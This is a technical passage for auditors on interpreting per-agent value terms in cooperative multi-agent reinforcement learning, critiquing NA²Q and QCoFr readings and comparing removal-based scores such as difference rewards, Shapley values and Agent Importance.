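Each $f$ is a *shape function*, a small neural network that turns one or two individual values into one number. Its weights can't be negative, so its output never falls when an individual value rises. An auditor can plot a single-agent function as a curve and a two-agent function as a heatmap.

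The credits $\alpha$ come from an attention calculation over all $m$ terms, single agents and pairs together:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(g_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(g_j)}, \qquad g_k = \big[(w_z z)^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_s s)\big]_k$$

Here $z$ contains a learned summary of each agent's history, $w_z$ and $w_s$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score $g_k$ measures how well the summaries and the state match for term $k$. The formula makes every credit positive and makes the credits sum to 1.

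The contribution of an agent or pair is $\alpha_k f_k$, where the credit $\alpha_k$ is a weight on the shape function's output $f_k$. The following invented numbers for a team of three show how much credit and contribution can differ.

| Term | Credit | Shape function's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Agent 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Agent 3 | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
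| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.95 |

The joint value is 3, with a baseline of 1.05. Agent 2's credit is three times agent 1's, but its contribution is only a quarter of agent 1's. Agents 1 and 3 have equal credits, but their contributions have opposite signs.

Agent 1 also appears in two pairs, so "agent 1's contribution" is ambiguous. Its own term is 0.60. Adding half of each pair's contribution gives 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.25. The equation doesn't determine how to divide a pair's contribution, so anyone who reports a single number for an agent has to state the rule they used.

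#### The credits in the foraging game

At step 4 of one foraging episode, agents 1 and 2 had credits of 0.02 and 0.03, and the pair had a credit of 0.10. Liu and colleagues call the pair's credit high and infer that the two agents have "captured the cooperative skill" of eating food together.

This pair has more credit than either of its members. But the credits sum to 1, so their average depends only on the number of terms. The average is about 0.17 for a team of three, which has six terms, and exactly 0.10 for a team of four, which has ten. Liu and colleagues trained one team of each size, so the "high" credit is average at best. We also can't tell from the credit how much value the pair added without the output of the pair's shape function.

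#### The contributions in StarCraft

Liu and colleagues do report contributions for the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots. They picked two moments and compared NA²Q's terms with the individual values from VDN and QMIX.

In the first, agent 3 runs away from its teammates because of a random action, which the training method inserts to make agents explore. Its contribution is lower than theirs, and Liu and colleagues take this to mean that it isn't helping the team. Part of this result follows from the design. An agent's best action is defined as the one with its highest individual value, and the shape function can't turn a lower value into a higher output, so a worse action can't raise the agent's own contribution at that moment. The design doesn't guarantee, however, that its contribution will be lower than its teammates'.

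In the second, agent 2 kites the enemies while agents 1 and 3 surround one of them. Agent 2's contribution is 1.089, and agents 1 and 3 have by far the highest contribution of any pair. These values make sense if agent 2 is distracting the enemies while the other two attack together.

Liu and colleagues then trained ten models with different random seeds, recorded 32 battles with each and plotted the shape functions. Most samples showed positive contributions from agents 1 and 3 and negative contributions from agent 2. They suggest this is because agent 2 kites and dies earlier, so it spends more of the battle dead, with a low value.

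Kiting thus explains both a high contribution in one frame and mostly negative contributions across ten models, and the two can be compatible. In another battle, which Liu and colleagues chart from start to finish, agent 2 contributes a lot early on, and the terms for its pairs stay low after it dies. But an explanation that fits both high and low contributions needs a separate test. One could compare agent 2's contributions before and after its death in all 320 battles, and check whether agent 2 is the unit that kites in each of the ten models. The fixed starting positions make a stable role plausible, though the unit that kites could still differ between separately trained teams.

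The plotted shape functions had a standard deviation of 0.124, which is small compared with a contribution of 1.089. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, and it suggests that retraining produces similar curves. It doesn't show that the curves divide the value correctly, because ten models with the same architecture could all make the same mistake. The plots also show contributions rising with individual values, "as expected", but the designers had all but ensured this by ruling out negative weights.

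### QCoFr: larger groups at linear cost

NA²Q includes terms only for single agents and pairs, partly because terms for larger groups are hard to plot and partly because there are so many of them. A team of $n$ agents has $2^n - 1$ possible groups, counting single agents. For the 27 Marines in one StarCraft scenario, a model would need 378 terms to cover single agents and pairs, but over 134 million to cover groups of every size.

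QCoFr, the method in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoids listing the groups. It builds each term as a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on:

$$\hat{Q}_k = \frac{1}{\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{q} + \dfrac{1}{\mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{q} + \dots + \dfrac{1}{\mathbf{w}_d \cdot \mathbf{q}}}}$$

Each $\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{q}$ is a weighted sum of all the individual values. A new level needs one more weight per agent, so the number of weights grows in proportion to the size of the team. The joint value is a weighted sum of several such fractions. An attention calculation like NA²Q's sets their credits. It uses summaries of the agents' histories that have passed through an information bottleneck, a component meant to discard irrelevant detail.

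To say anything about groups, one has to rewrite the fractions as a sum of products:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{p_1, \dots, p_n} c_{p_1 \dots p_n}\, Q_1^{p_1} Q_2^{p_2} \cdots Q_n^{p_n}$$

The coefficient of $Q_3 Q_4$ then belongs to the pair of agents 3 and 4, and the coefficient of $Q_1 Q_3 Q_4$ belongs to the group of agents 1, 3 and 4. The depth $d$ is supposed to set the size of the largest group.

The published formula leaves this step unclear. With two levels, writing $a = \mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{q}$ and $b = \mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{q}$ gives

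$$\frac{1}{a + 1/b} = \frac{b}{1 + ab} = b - ab^2 + a^2b^3 - \dots$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are sums of individual values, so this series contains products of one, three or five values but never two. Coefficients for pairs must therefore come from something the formula omits, such as constants inside the levels, or from an expansion around values other than zero. To reproduce a pair's coefficient, an auditor would have to know which.

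The main published reading is in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* and comes from a battle of five Marines against six. In one frame from a model of depth 2, agents 3 and 4 fire on the same enemy, as do agents 3 and 5. These pairs score 3.884 and 3.339, respectively. Agent 1, which is retreating with low health, scores 0.552. The paper calls these numbers contributions in its discussion but weights in the chart's caption.

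If 3.884 and 0.552 are coefficients, the contributions could rank in the opposite order. Suppose, with invented values, that agents 3 and 4 have individual values of 0.2 and 0.3, and agent 1, which is retreating, has a value of 2. The pair would then contribute 3.884 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.23, and agent 1 would contribute 0.552 × 2 ≈ 1.10.

The depth also affects which groups appear important. In a second frame, from a model of depth 4, most of the top-ranked terms belong to larger groups, such as agents 1, 3 and 4. The QCoFr experiments also used depth 4 to measure win rates on this map, so the pair scores describe a shallower model than the one in the benchmark comparison. Since the two frames come from different models, comparing them can't show which account of the team is better.

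QCoFr also reports value terms for three Stalkers fighting five Zealots. Agent 2, which kites four enemies alone, has the highest individual score (1.337), and agents 1 and 3 form the strongest pair. NA²Q gives the same ranking in its selected frame. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but the two research groups overlap, and they chose the frames and explained the numbers after seeing them.

None of these StarCraft readings can be checked against a log like the one of pickups and deliveries in Fetch. Such a log would be harder to make for StarCraft, because a unit that distracts four enemies may help the team greatly without dealing any damage. Without an independent record of what each unit contributed, a match between a number and a plausible story is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had sampled frames at random and asked observers to rank the units before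 seeing the numbers.

### Why the terms don't identify what an agent used

Even a perfectly accurate set of terms would leave the auditor's main question open. Every mixing network above receives an agent's individual value after the agent's own network has compressed its whole history into that number. Suppose that only agent $i$ observes a feature $x$, and that $x$ affects the joint value only through $Q_i$. For small changes in $x$, the chain rule gives

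$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \cdot \frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial x}$$

The first factor measures how much the agent's value affects the total, and the mixing network determines it. The second factor measures how much the feature affects the agent's value. It depends on the agent's own network and does not appear in any list of credits or contributions. In Fetch, for example, agent 2's term could spike before a delivery because the agent sees the drop point or because it has counted its steps since the pickup.

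In NA²Q and QCoFr, observations also affect the joint value through the credits, which depend on summaries of the agents' histories. This changes how much a term counts during training. The trained agent still chooses its action by comparing its individual values, so a credit that responds to a feature doesn't show that the action does.

In both the lamp team and the clock team, the joint value of the trained behaviour is 10 at every step of a training episode, ignoring discounting, because the team is always on course for its 10 points. If VDN splits this value equally between the agents, each agent's term is 5 throughout the episode. At step 5, an agent's term for lifting is 5 in the lamp team because the lamp is lit, and 5 in the clock team because the count has reached five, so the printed terms are the same for both teams.

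A more elaborate mixing network doesn't help. If the auditor attached the same trained NA²Q mixer to both teams, the mixer would receive the same individual values, states and histories from each, so it would return the same credits and contributions. Two separately trained mixers might return different numbers, but the auditor couldn't tell from them which team watches the lamp. The terms would help distinguish the teams if the lamp lit at the wrong step, but the auditor could then distinguish them by watching which team lifts.

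## Check whether the value terms are uniquely determined

Training fits only the joint value, so two models can have identical totals and actions in every case but very different value terms for the same agent. Before interpreting a high or negative term, the auditor should check whether a different value would have fit equally well.

### Two ways to split the same total

Suppose two agents each choose between action 0 and action 1. The table shows the joint values and two VDN models that reproduce them.

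| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Joint value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1 + 1 | −9 + 11 |
| 1, 0 | 5 | 4 + 1 | −6 + 11 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 1 + 2 | −9 + 12 |
| 1, 1 | 6 | 4 + 2 | −6 + 12 |

In both models each agent prefers action 1, and the joint value when both choose it is 6. But agent 1 looks like the more valuable member in model A, where it contributes 4 of the 6 points, and seems to reduce the team's value by 6 points in model B. Only the differences between an agent's own actions are the same in both models, with action 1 worth 3 more than action 0 for agent 1 and 1 more for agent 2.

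Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), some of whom also created QPLEX, derived the full set of solutions in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. If every agent observes the whole state $s$, one round of fitting VDN's sum to a target $y$ gives

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big]}_{\text{expected outcome}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[y(s,\mathbf{a})\big]}_{\text{counterfactual baseline}} + \underbrace{w_i(s)}_{\text{arbitrary}}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(s) = 0$$

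The expected outcome is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates act as they did in the training data. The baseline is a fraction of the average target over everyone's actions, including agent $i$'s. Subtracting the baseline gives something close to a difference reward, which compares the team's result with what it would have been without the agent's choice. The fraction makes the terms add up. If a team of three agents gets 6 whatever they do, each agent's term is 6 − 4 = 2, and the three terms sum to 6. Subtracting the full average would leave every agent with 0. The term $w_i$ can be any function of the state, as long as the agents' functions sum to zero.

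In the example, if all four pairs of actions are equally common, the average target is 4 and the baseline is 2. Agent 1's expected outcomes are 2.5 and 5.5, so its values are 0.5 and 3.5, plus $w_1$. Agent 2's values are 1.5 and 2.5, plus $w_2$. Setting $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = -0.5$ gives model A, and setting $w_1 = -9.5$ and $w_2 = 9.5$ gives model B.

Wang and colleagues set $w$ aside because it cancels in the sum and doesn't affect any agent's choice. That is reasonable for studying how training behaves, but an auditor who reads the terms can't ignore $w$. The lamp team's terms of 5 and 5 could just as well be 2 and 8. $w$ can also change from step to step. If both agents can count steps, one agent's term could jump by 10 at step 3 while the other's drops by 10, so without a log like the one in Fetch, a spike at a moment that looks significant may mean nothing.

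The theorem rests on two strong assumptions. While gathering data, the agents must choose their actions independently and try every action, and each agent's observation must reveal the state. Foraging and StarCraft agents see only part of the state, and Wang and colleagues added the full state to every observation in their own StarCraft experiments. The data assumption is doubtful too, because training usually draws on stored episodes from many stages of learning, during which the agents' behavior changes together. Without these assumptions the formula may fail, but adding 10 to one term and subtracting 10 from another still leaves the sum unchanged. Sharing one network among the agents, as NA²Q does, limits such shifts unless the network's input also identifies the agent.

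When a sum can't fit the joint values, the gaps between actions depend on how the agents behaved while collecting data. In the two-step game from Rashid and colleagues, the team gets 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Switching from A to B gains agent 1 either 1 or 7, depending on its partner's action. If the partner plays A and B equally often, the formula gives a gap of 4, close to the 4.2 in the values VDN learned. If the partner plays B nine times out of ten, the gap is 6.4.

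### Moving value between agents and pairs

A model with a pair term can fit this game exactly, and in many ways. Here are four of them.

| Decomposition | Baseline | Each agent's term for A, B | Pair's term for neither, one or both playing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the pair | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1, 8 |
| Some in the single terms | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 6 |
| Purified, B played 50% of the time | 2.5 | −2, 2 | 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 |
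| Purified, B played 90% of the time | 6.66 | −5.76, 0.64 | 4.86, −0.54, 0.06 |

When both agents play B, the joint value is always 8, but the pair's contribution is 8, 6, 1.5 or 0.06, depending on the decomposition. A statement such as "this pair contributes far more than its members" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decomposition used.

Statisticians know this problem from additive models, which predict an outcome as a sum of functions of single inputs and sometimes pairs of inputs. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose that a pair term should keep only what the single terms can't express. To purify a pair's table, they subtract each row's average and add it to the matching value of the row input's single term, then do the same with the columns and the column input's single term. They repeat this until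 every row and column averages zero, then move the averages of the single terms into the baseline. These steps don't change the model's predictions.

Purification can change the interpretation a lot. In a model of California house prices, the raw latitude-longitude term placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed the error.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without such a constraint in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*. They generated data from three known formulas and measured how well each model ranked the terms in the formula above those that weren't, with 0.5 as chance level. Neural additive models with pair terms scored between 0.31 and 0.38. A network built so that every term averages zero over each of its inputs scored between 0.94 and 1.00. NA²Q extends neural additive models to teams, so its terms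 may have the same problem, though NA²Q learns both its shape functions and their inputs, the individual values.

The averages in a purification depend on a chosen distribution, as the last two rows of the table show. If both agents nearly always play B, the baseline already includes almost all the value of playing B together. A pair can then have a contribution near zero *because* it coordinates reliably. Lengerich and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they modelled risk scores from COMPAS, a system used in US bail decisions. The choice of distribution considerably changed the strength of the single effects, but not their signs. An auditor who publishes purified terms should therefore also publish the distribution.

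### How much freedom NA²Q leaves

If a designer places no limits on pair terms, the choice of decomposition can change what the team does. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of two agents earns 3 if both choose action 0, 2 if both choose action 1, and nothing otherwise. Suppose each agent's own term is 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, while the pair's term is 3 when both choose 0, −1 when they differ and 0 when both choose 1. (The published proof has −2 for the mismatches, but −1 is needed to match its table.) These terms add up to the correct team rewards, but if each agent follows its own term, both pick action 1 and the team earns 2 instead of 3.

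NA²Q's non-negative weights and positive credits rule this out, because they make each agent's favourite action the best one for the joint value too. The weights also prevent a reversal that ordinary additive models allow. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) illustrate it in *SCAN*:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2)$$

The effect of $x_1$ on its own is positive on the left and negative on the right. They conclude that the raw terms of such a model "cannot be used directly for interpretation" and purify them after training. In NA²Q, a single-agent curve can't turn downwards like this. It can still flatten, though, because the pair's shape function receives the same individual value and can take over some or all of the rise. This transfer is exact as long as the ratio between the two credits stays constant.

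The level of the curves is much less restricted. NA²Q's credits sum to 1, so adding 3 to every shape function's output raises the weighted sum by 3, and the baseline can fall by 3 to compensate. The table applies this shift to the invented team of three from the previous section.

| Term | Credit | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Agent 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
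| Agent 3 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Baseline | | 1.05 | −1.95 |
| Joint value | | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Agent 3's contribution turns positive and agent 2's overtakes agent 1's, but the joint value and the policy are unchanged. The fit therefore doesn't determine the sign of the mostly negative contributions that Liu and colleagues reported for agent 2 in StarCraft. Adding *different* amounts to different terms would usually change the joint value, because the credits also depend on the agents' histories, while the baseline depends only on the state.

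The same contribution can also come from a smaller credit and a larger shape function output. Agent 2's contribution of 0.15 could come from a credit of 0.15 and an output of 1.0 instead of 0.30 and 0.5. The credits must still sum to 1, but the remaining 0.15 could be added to the credit for the pair of agents 2 and 3 without changing its contribution, because the pair's output is zero. This exchange is harder to maintain over a whole episode, because the credits change with the state and the shape functions receive only individual values.

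Liu and colleagues mention pureGAM, an additive model with extra constraints on its terms, in their related work, but NA²Q's training loss includes no such constraint.

### When teammates' values rise and fall together

Purification doesn't remove ambiguity that comes from related inputs. Statisticians call this *concurvity*: some functions of the inputs, not all zero, add up to a constant, so one can add them to the model without changing its predictions on the data. However, according to a theorem in *Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022), if an input is independent of the others, a model whose predictions converge to the truth also recovers that input's own effect, up to a constant.

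Teammates' individual values are unlikely to be independent, because they all tend to fall when a battle goes badly. In the extreme case, if agents 1 and 2 always have equal values, then $2Q_1$, $Q_1 + Q_2$, $2Q_2$ and $5Q_1 - 3Q_2$ all give the same total. Requiring non-negative weights rules out only the last, so agent 1's share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Random exploration helps to separate the agents, because it lowers one agent's value while its teammates act as before.

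As a remedy, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) propose in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* to penalise correlation between the outputs of the shape functions during training. They trained neural additive models on Californian house prices from 60 random starting points, with and without the penalty. The penalty made the importance of correlated inputs more consistent between runs, but the average test error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. They left pair terms to future work.

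A consistent answer isn't necessarily correct. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that when two inputs are identical, the penalised model has to pick one arbitrarily. The outputs can also remain related in ways that correlation doesn't measure. In one of their examples, models using two different sets of three inputs had almost equal errors, 0.528 and 0.539, but implied different explanations of what drives the outcome. They favour showing experts several good solutions instead of one. This seems better for a cooperating team than the penalty, which would discourage the teammates' terms from moving together even when the agents do succeed and fail together.

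### Checks on a trained team

The safest number to report is the change in joint value when one agent switches its action and everything else stays the same. In VDN, this is the difference between that agent's individual values for the two actions. In NA²Q, the auditor must calculate it from the joint value, because an agent's network could double all its individual values and the shape functions could halve them, leaving the joint value unchanged. The result doesn't depend on how the mixing network divides the total, but its accuracy depends on how well training estimated the values of actions that the agents rarely tried.

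The auditor can also report contributions for agents and pairs by purifying the joint value at a recorded moment. Three foraging agents with six actions each have only 216 joint actions. NA²Q's credits stay fixed when the state and histories are held fixed, so the auditor can calculate all 216 joint values and centre them over a stated distribution of actions. Any two models with the same joint values will then give the same terms.

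Refitting the model with and without pair terms shows how much an agent's contribution depends on the model's form. Liu and colleagues trained versions of NA²Q with single-agent terms only, with pairs and with groups of three, but they used them to compare win rates. Comparing the contributions would also be useful, but they could differ partly because separately trained teams may play differently. Freezing one team's agents and fitting several mixing networks to the same recorded joint values would avoid this problem. If an agent's contribution is large in one network and close to zero in another that fits equally well, the auditor should report the range.

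Terms need to be centred before comparing them across random seeds, because otherwise a shift that leaves the total unchanged looks like disagreement. In NA²Q's test with ten seeds, even the uncentred curves varied little. This is evidence that training on that map produces similar single-agent curves, even though the freedom described above would allow them to differ. But the test covered only one map and left out the curves for pairs, and the models' shared design could favour the same arbitrary level every time. One way to check this is to start some runs with the shape functions shifted up and the baseline shifted down to match, then see whether training reverses the shift.

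## Measure what the team loses when an agent is removed or replaced

An auditor can run the team with and without an agent and use the difference in results as that agent's score, instead of reading the terms inside a mixing network. This score can't shift from one agent to another while the team's behaviour stays the same, and it can be computed even after the designers have dropped the mixing network. However, it depends heavily on what the auditor chooses to substitute for the missing agent's actions.

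### Difference rewards and COMA

A *difference reward* compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ and its teammates had acted as before:

$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{a}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. In the crate task, the team gets 10 points if both agents lift at step 5. If agent 1 waits instead, agent 2 lifts alone and the team loses a point, so agent 1's difference reward is 10 − (−1) = 11. Agent 2's is also 11. The two rewards sum to 22, more than twice what the team earned, because each includes everything that depends on both agents.

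In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert used scores of this kind to train agents. Because the second term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, anything the agent does to raise its own score also raises the team's reward. They also tested an "aristocrat" version, which replaces the default action with an average over the agent's possible actions.

COMA, the training method that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, has a similar form. Because a sensible default action can be hard to choose, it compares the agent's action with the agent's own policy $\pi_i$:

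$$A_i = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q_{tot}\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big)$$

The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*. A network called the critic learns to estimate the joint values during training, so COMA needs no extra simulations.

If agent 1 lifts with probability 0.9 at step 5, and we ignore later steps, the baseline is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9, so lifting scores 1.1 and waiting scores −9.9. Weighted by how often the agent does each, the scores average 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. This average is zero for every agent in every situation, because COMA compares each action with the agent's usual behaviour. That comparison helps in training, but an auditor who averaged the scores over many episodes would get zero even for an indispensable agent.

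### Shapley values

A difference reward measures how much the full team's score drops when one agent is removed, and ignores smaller groups. Suppose agent 1 scores 6 with either partner, all three agents together also score 6, and every other group scores 0. Removing agent 1 lowers the team's score by 6. Removing agent 2 or agent 3 doesn't change the score, because the other can do the same job. The difference rewards are therefore 6, 0 and 0, even though agent 1 scores nothing without a partner.

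The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a shared payoff, takes the smaller groups into account. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the team's payoff when that agent joins, taken over every possible order of adding the agents one at a time.

| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
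| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ earns and $N$ is the full team of $n$ agents, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before agent $i$. The agents' values sum to the difference in $v$ between the full team and an empty one. Interchangeable agents get equal values, and an agent that adds nothing to any group gets zero. This is the only formula that has these properties and also gives each agent the sum of its separate values when two games are added together. But the properties hold for a given $v$, and in a trained team the auditor has to construct $v$ by deciding what absent agents do.

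Designers also use Shapley values to train agents. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) give absent agents default actions, use a learned critic to estimate the resulting joint values, and train each agent on its estimated Shapley value. SHAQ brings Shapley values into Q-learning, and *Shapley Machine* (2025) extends them to teams in which the designers control only some of the agents. Dividing the reward more fairly may help a team learn faster, but agents are still rewarded for the results of their actions, regardless of which cues prompted them.

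### What takes the agent's place

The next table shows agent 1's removal score over steps 1 to 5 of a crate episode, with agent 2 following its trained policy throughout. The normal total is 10.

| What agent 1 does instead | Team's expected total | Agent 1's score |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at every step | −1 | 11 |
| Lifts or waits at random, with equal chances | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Copies agent 2's action | 10 | 0 |
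| Follows its own trained policy | 10 | 0 |

The random agent loses the team an average of 2 points over the first four steps and gains it an average of 4.5 at the fifth. All four scores are correct, but they measure different things, so a contribution is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) measured how much Shapley values depend on what absent agents do. They used Harvest, a game in which six agents gather apples and can stop a tree from producing more by picking it bare. They had absent agents do nothing, act at random, or take the action of a randomly chosen player in the group. The values with inactive agents differed from those with another player's actions by 73.1 reward units on average. The gap between the other two options was 20.5. For comparison, the whole team earned about 450 units, or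 75 per agent.

Heuillet and colleagues prefer to replace an agent with an inactive one because randomly moving agents do damage, such as stripping trees. That is sensible in Harvest, but an inactive agent is still in the environment, where it can block teammates' paths and they can still see it. If an agent already stands idle in a doorway, replacing its actions with "do nothing" gives it a score of exactly zero, while taking it off the map might improve the team's result.

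The auditor also has to choose how to estimate the alternative outcome. Rerunning whole episodes lets the teammates react to the change and captures delayed effects, but it is slow. Using 1,000 samples per agent, Heuillet and colleagues took about ten hours to score five Harvest agents on a desktop processor. A learned critic produces an estimate immediately, but in a fully trained crate team no agent ever lifts alone, so the critic's estimate for a lone lift depends on mistakes the agents made early in training.

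Exact Shapley values also require a result for every possible group of agents, and the number of groups doubles with each additional agent. Most researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of groups. In a chase game with three equally fast predators, Heuillet and colleagues' estimates were within 5% of the exact values on average. When they gave the predators different speeds, the error reached 53% for the slowest predator, mainly because its value was close to zero.

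Sampling also needs the right weights. If an auditor of the three-agent team above drew every group of teammates with equal probability, agent 1's average contribution would be 4.5 and the others' would be 1.5 each. These add up to 7.5, although the team earns only 6. Drawing random joining orders instead avoids this error.

### Checking scores against known contributions

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, propose a cheaper score called Agent Importance. At each step, they copy the environment once per agent. In agent $i$'s copy, that agent does nothing while the others act normally. Its score is the average difference between the real reward and the copy's:

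$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^t - r^t_{-i}\big)$$

This takes one extra simulated step per agent, or 20 steps for 20 agents. Exact Shapley values would instead require evaluating more than a million groups of agents, and Mahjoub and colleagues needed about two hours to calculate them for a single step.

They compared the Agent Importance scores with Shapley values and with the individual rewards that the foraging and warehouse environments record but don't show to the agents. With four agents in each environment, all three measures were strongly correlated. Shapley values matched the ranking by individual reward somewhat more consistently than Agent Importance did. In a version of foraging with agents fixed at levels 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance also ranked them in the expected order.

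Foraging is a favourable test for Agent Importance, however. The method compares rewards within one step, so an agent that walks ten squares to reach food gets no credit until it loads the food. The individual rewards also arrive at that moment, so the method's scores are more likely to agree with them. A StarCraft unit that lures enemies away so that its teammates can win 20 steps later would get little credit.

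Mahjoub and colleagues also used the scores to investigate why MAA2C, an older and simpler algorithm, beat MAPPO in foraging. In the run they plotted, MAA2C's agents ended up with more similar scores than MAPPO's, which the researchers suggest reflects better cooperation. This explanation is plausible because agents' levels change at random between episodes, so no agent should dominate over time. But the plot covers one random seed, and the similar scores could result from learning the task well rather than cause it.

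A stricter check is possible when researchers build the reward themselves. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, study teams that act in a fixed order, with each agent seeing the earlier agents' actions. An agent's credit is the change in the expected team reward $R$ when its action becomes known:

$$C_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}]$$

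The credit includes the agent's influence on the agents that act after it. To estimate it, COSAC fits a model of the team reward to recorded episodes and uses the agents' policies to simulate what the later agents would have done. In an artificial task with 16 agents and known rewards, COSAC's mean squared error was about half that of a method that reruns the later agents in the real environment, and about a thirtieth of that from giving every agent the same credit.

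COSAC's standard model adds up one term per agent, so it has the same weakness as VDN. Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on a game that gives 1 point if two agents' choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. The model explained only 18% of the variation in new rewards. Adding a term for every pair of choices raised this to 64% and cut the error in the second agent's credit from 1.742 to 0.643. An auditor without the exact credits could still have found the problem by checking how well the model predicted new rewards.

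### Scores for single moments

Averages over episodes don't show when an agent matters. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents EMAI, a method that scores every agent's importance at every step. It pairs each agent with a masking agent, a learned policy that receives the same observation and decides whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for each action they randomise but penalises them for moving the team's return away from its usual level, so they learn to randomise the actions that matter least. An agent's importance score is therefore higher when its action is less likely to be masked.

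To test the scores, Chen and colleagues randomised the top-ranked agent's action at each step and measured the change in the episode's reward. They divided this by the change from randomising an agent chosen by chance, so a ratio of 1 means the ranking is no better than chance. On seven tasks, with 500 episodes each, EMAI's ratio was 11% to 118% higher than those of three other methods, one of which ranked agents by value terms like those in QMIX. On the task with 27 Marines against 30, the other methods' ratios were near or below 1.

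This result is another reason not to rely on value terms to identify which agents matter. But the test favours EMAI, because it learned from the effects of random actions and the test also used random actions.

Chen and colleagues also added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations. In the same Marine battle, the reward fell by 1.41 on average with EMAI's ranking and by 0.35 to 0.48 with the other rankings. The agents that EMAI picked must therefore have responded to their observations. But because the noise was spread throughout each observation, this test can't show which feature they used.

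Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward out altogether. Their Intended Cooperation Values measure how an agent's action affects its teammates' decisions. One version uses a teammate's certainty about what to do next:

$$\text{certainty}_j = \log |\mathcal{A}_j| - H(A_j \mid s)$$

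Here $|\mathcal{A}_j|$ is the number of actions available to teammate $j$ and $H$ is the entropy of its policy. Certainty is zero if the teammate picks among its actions uniformly at random and highest if it always picks the same one. To isolate agent $i$'s effect, the method updates only agent $i$'s part of the state and records how much its teammates' certainty changes. It then averages these changes over time and over the order in which it updates the agents.

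In a foraging task, all the agents had to surround the same apple. When one agent moved to the square below the apple, its teammates became more certain where to go, and the estimated value of the situation rose. Over 500 episodes, agents that made their teammates more certain generally raised the value too. This link does not always hold outside a cooperating team. In a game of tag, approaching predators made the prey more certain of what to do, apparently because it had to flee, but lowered its expected reward.

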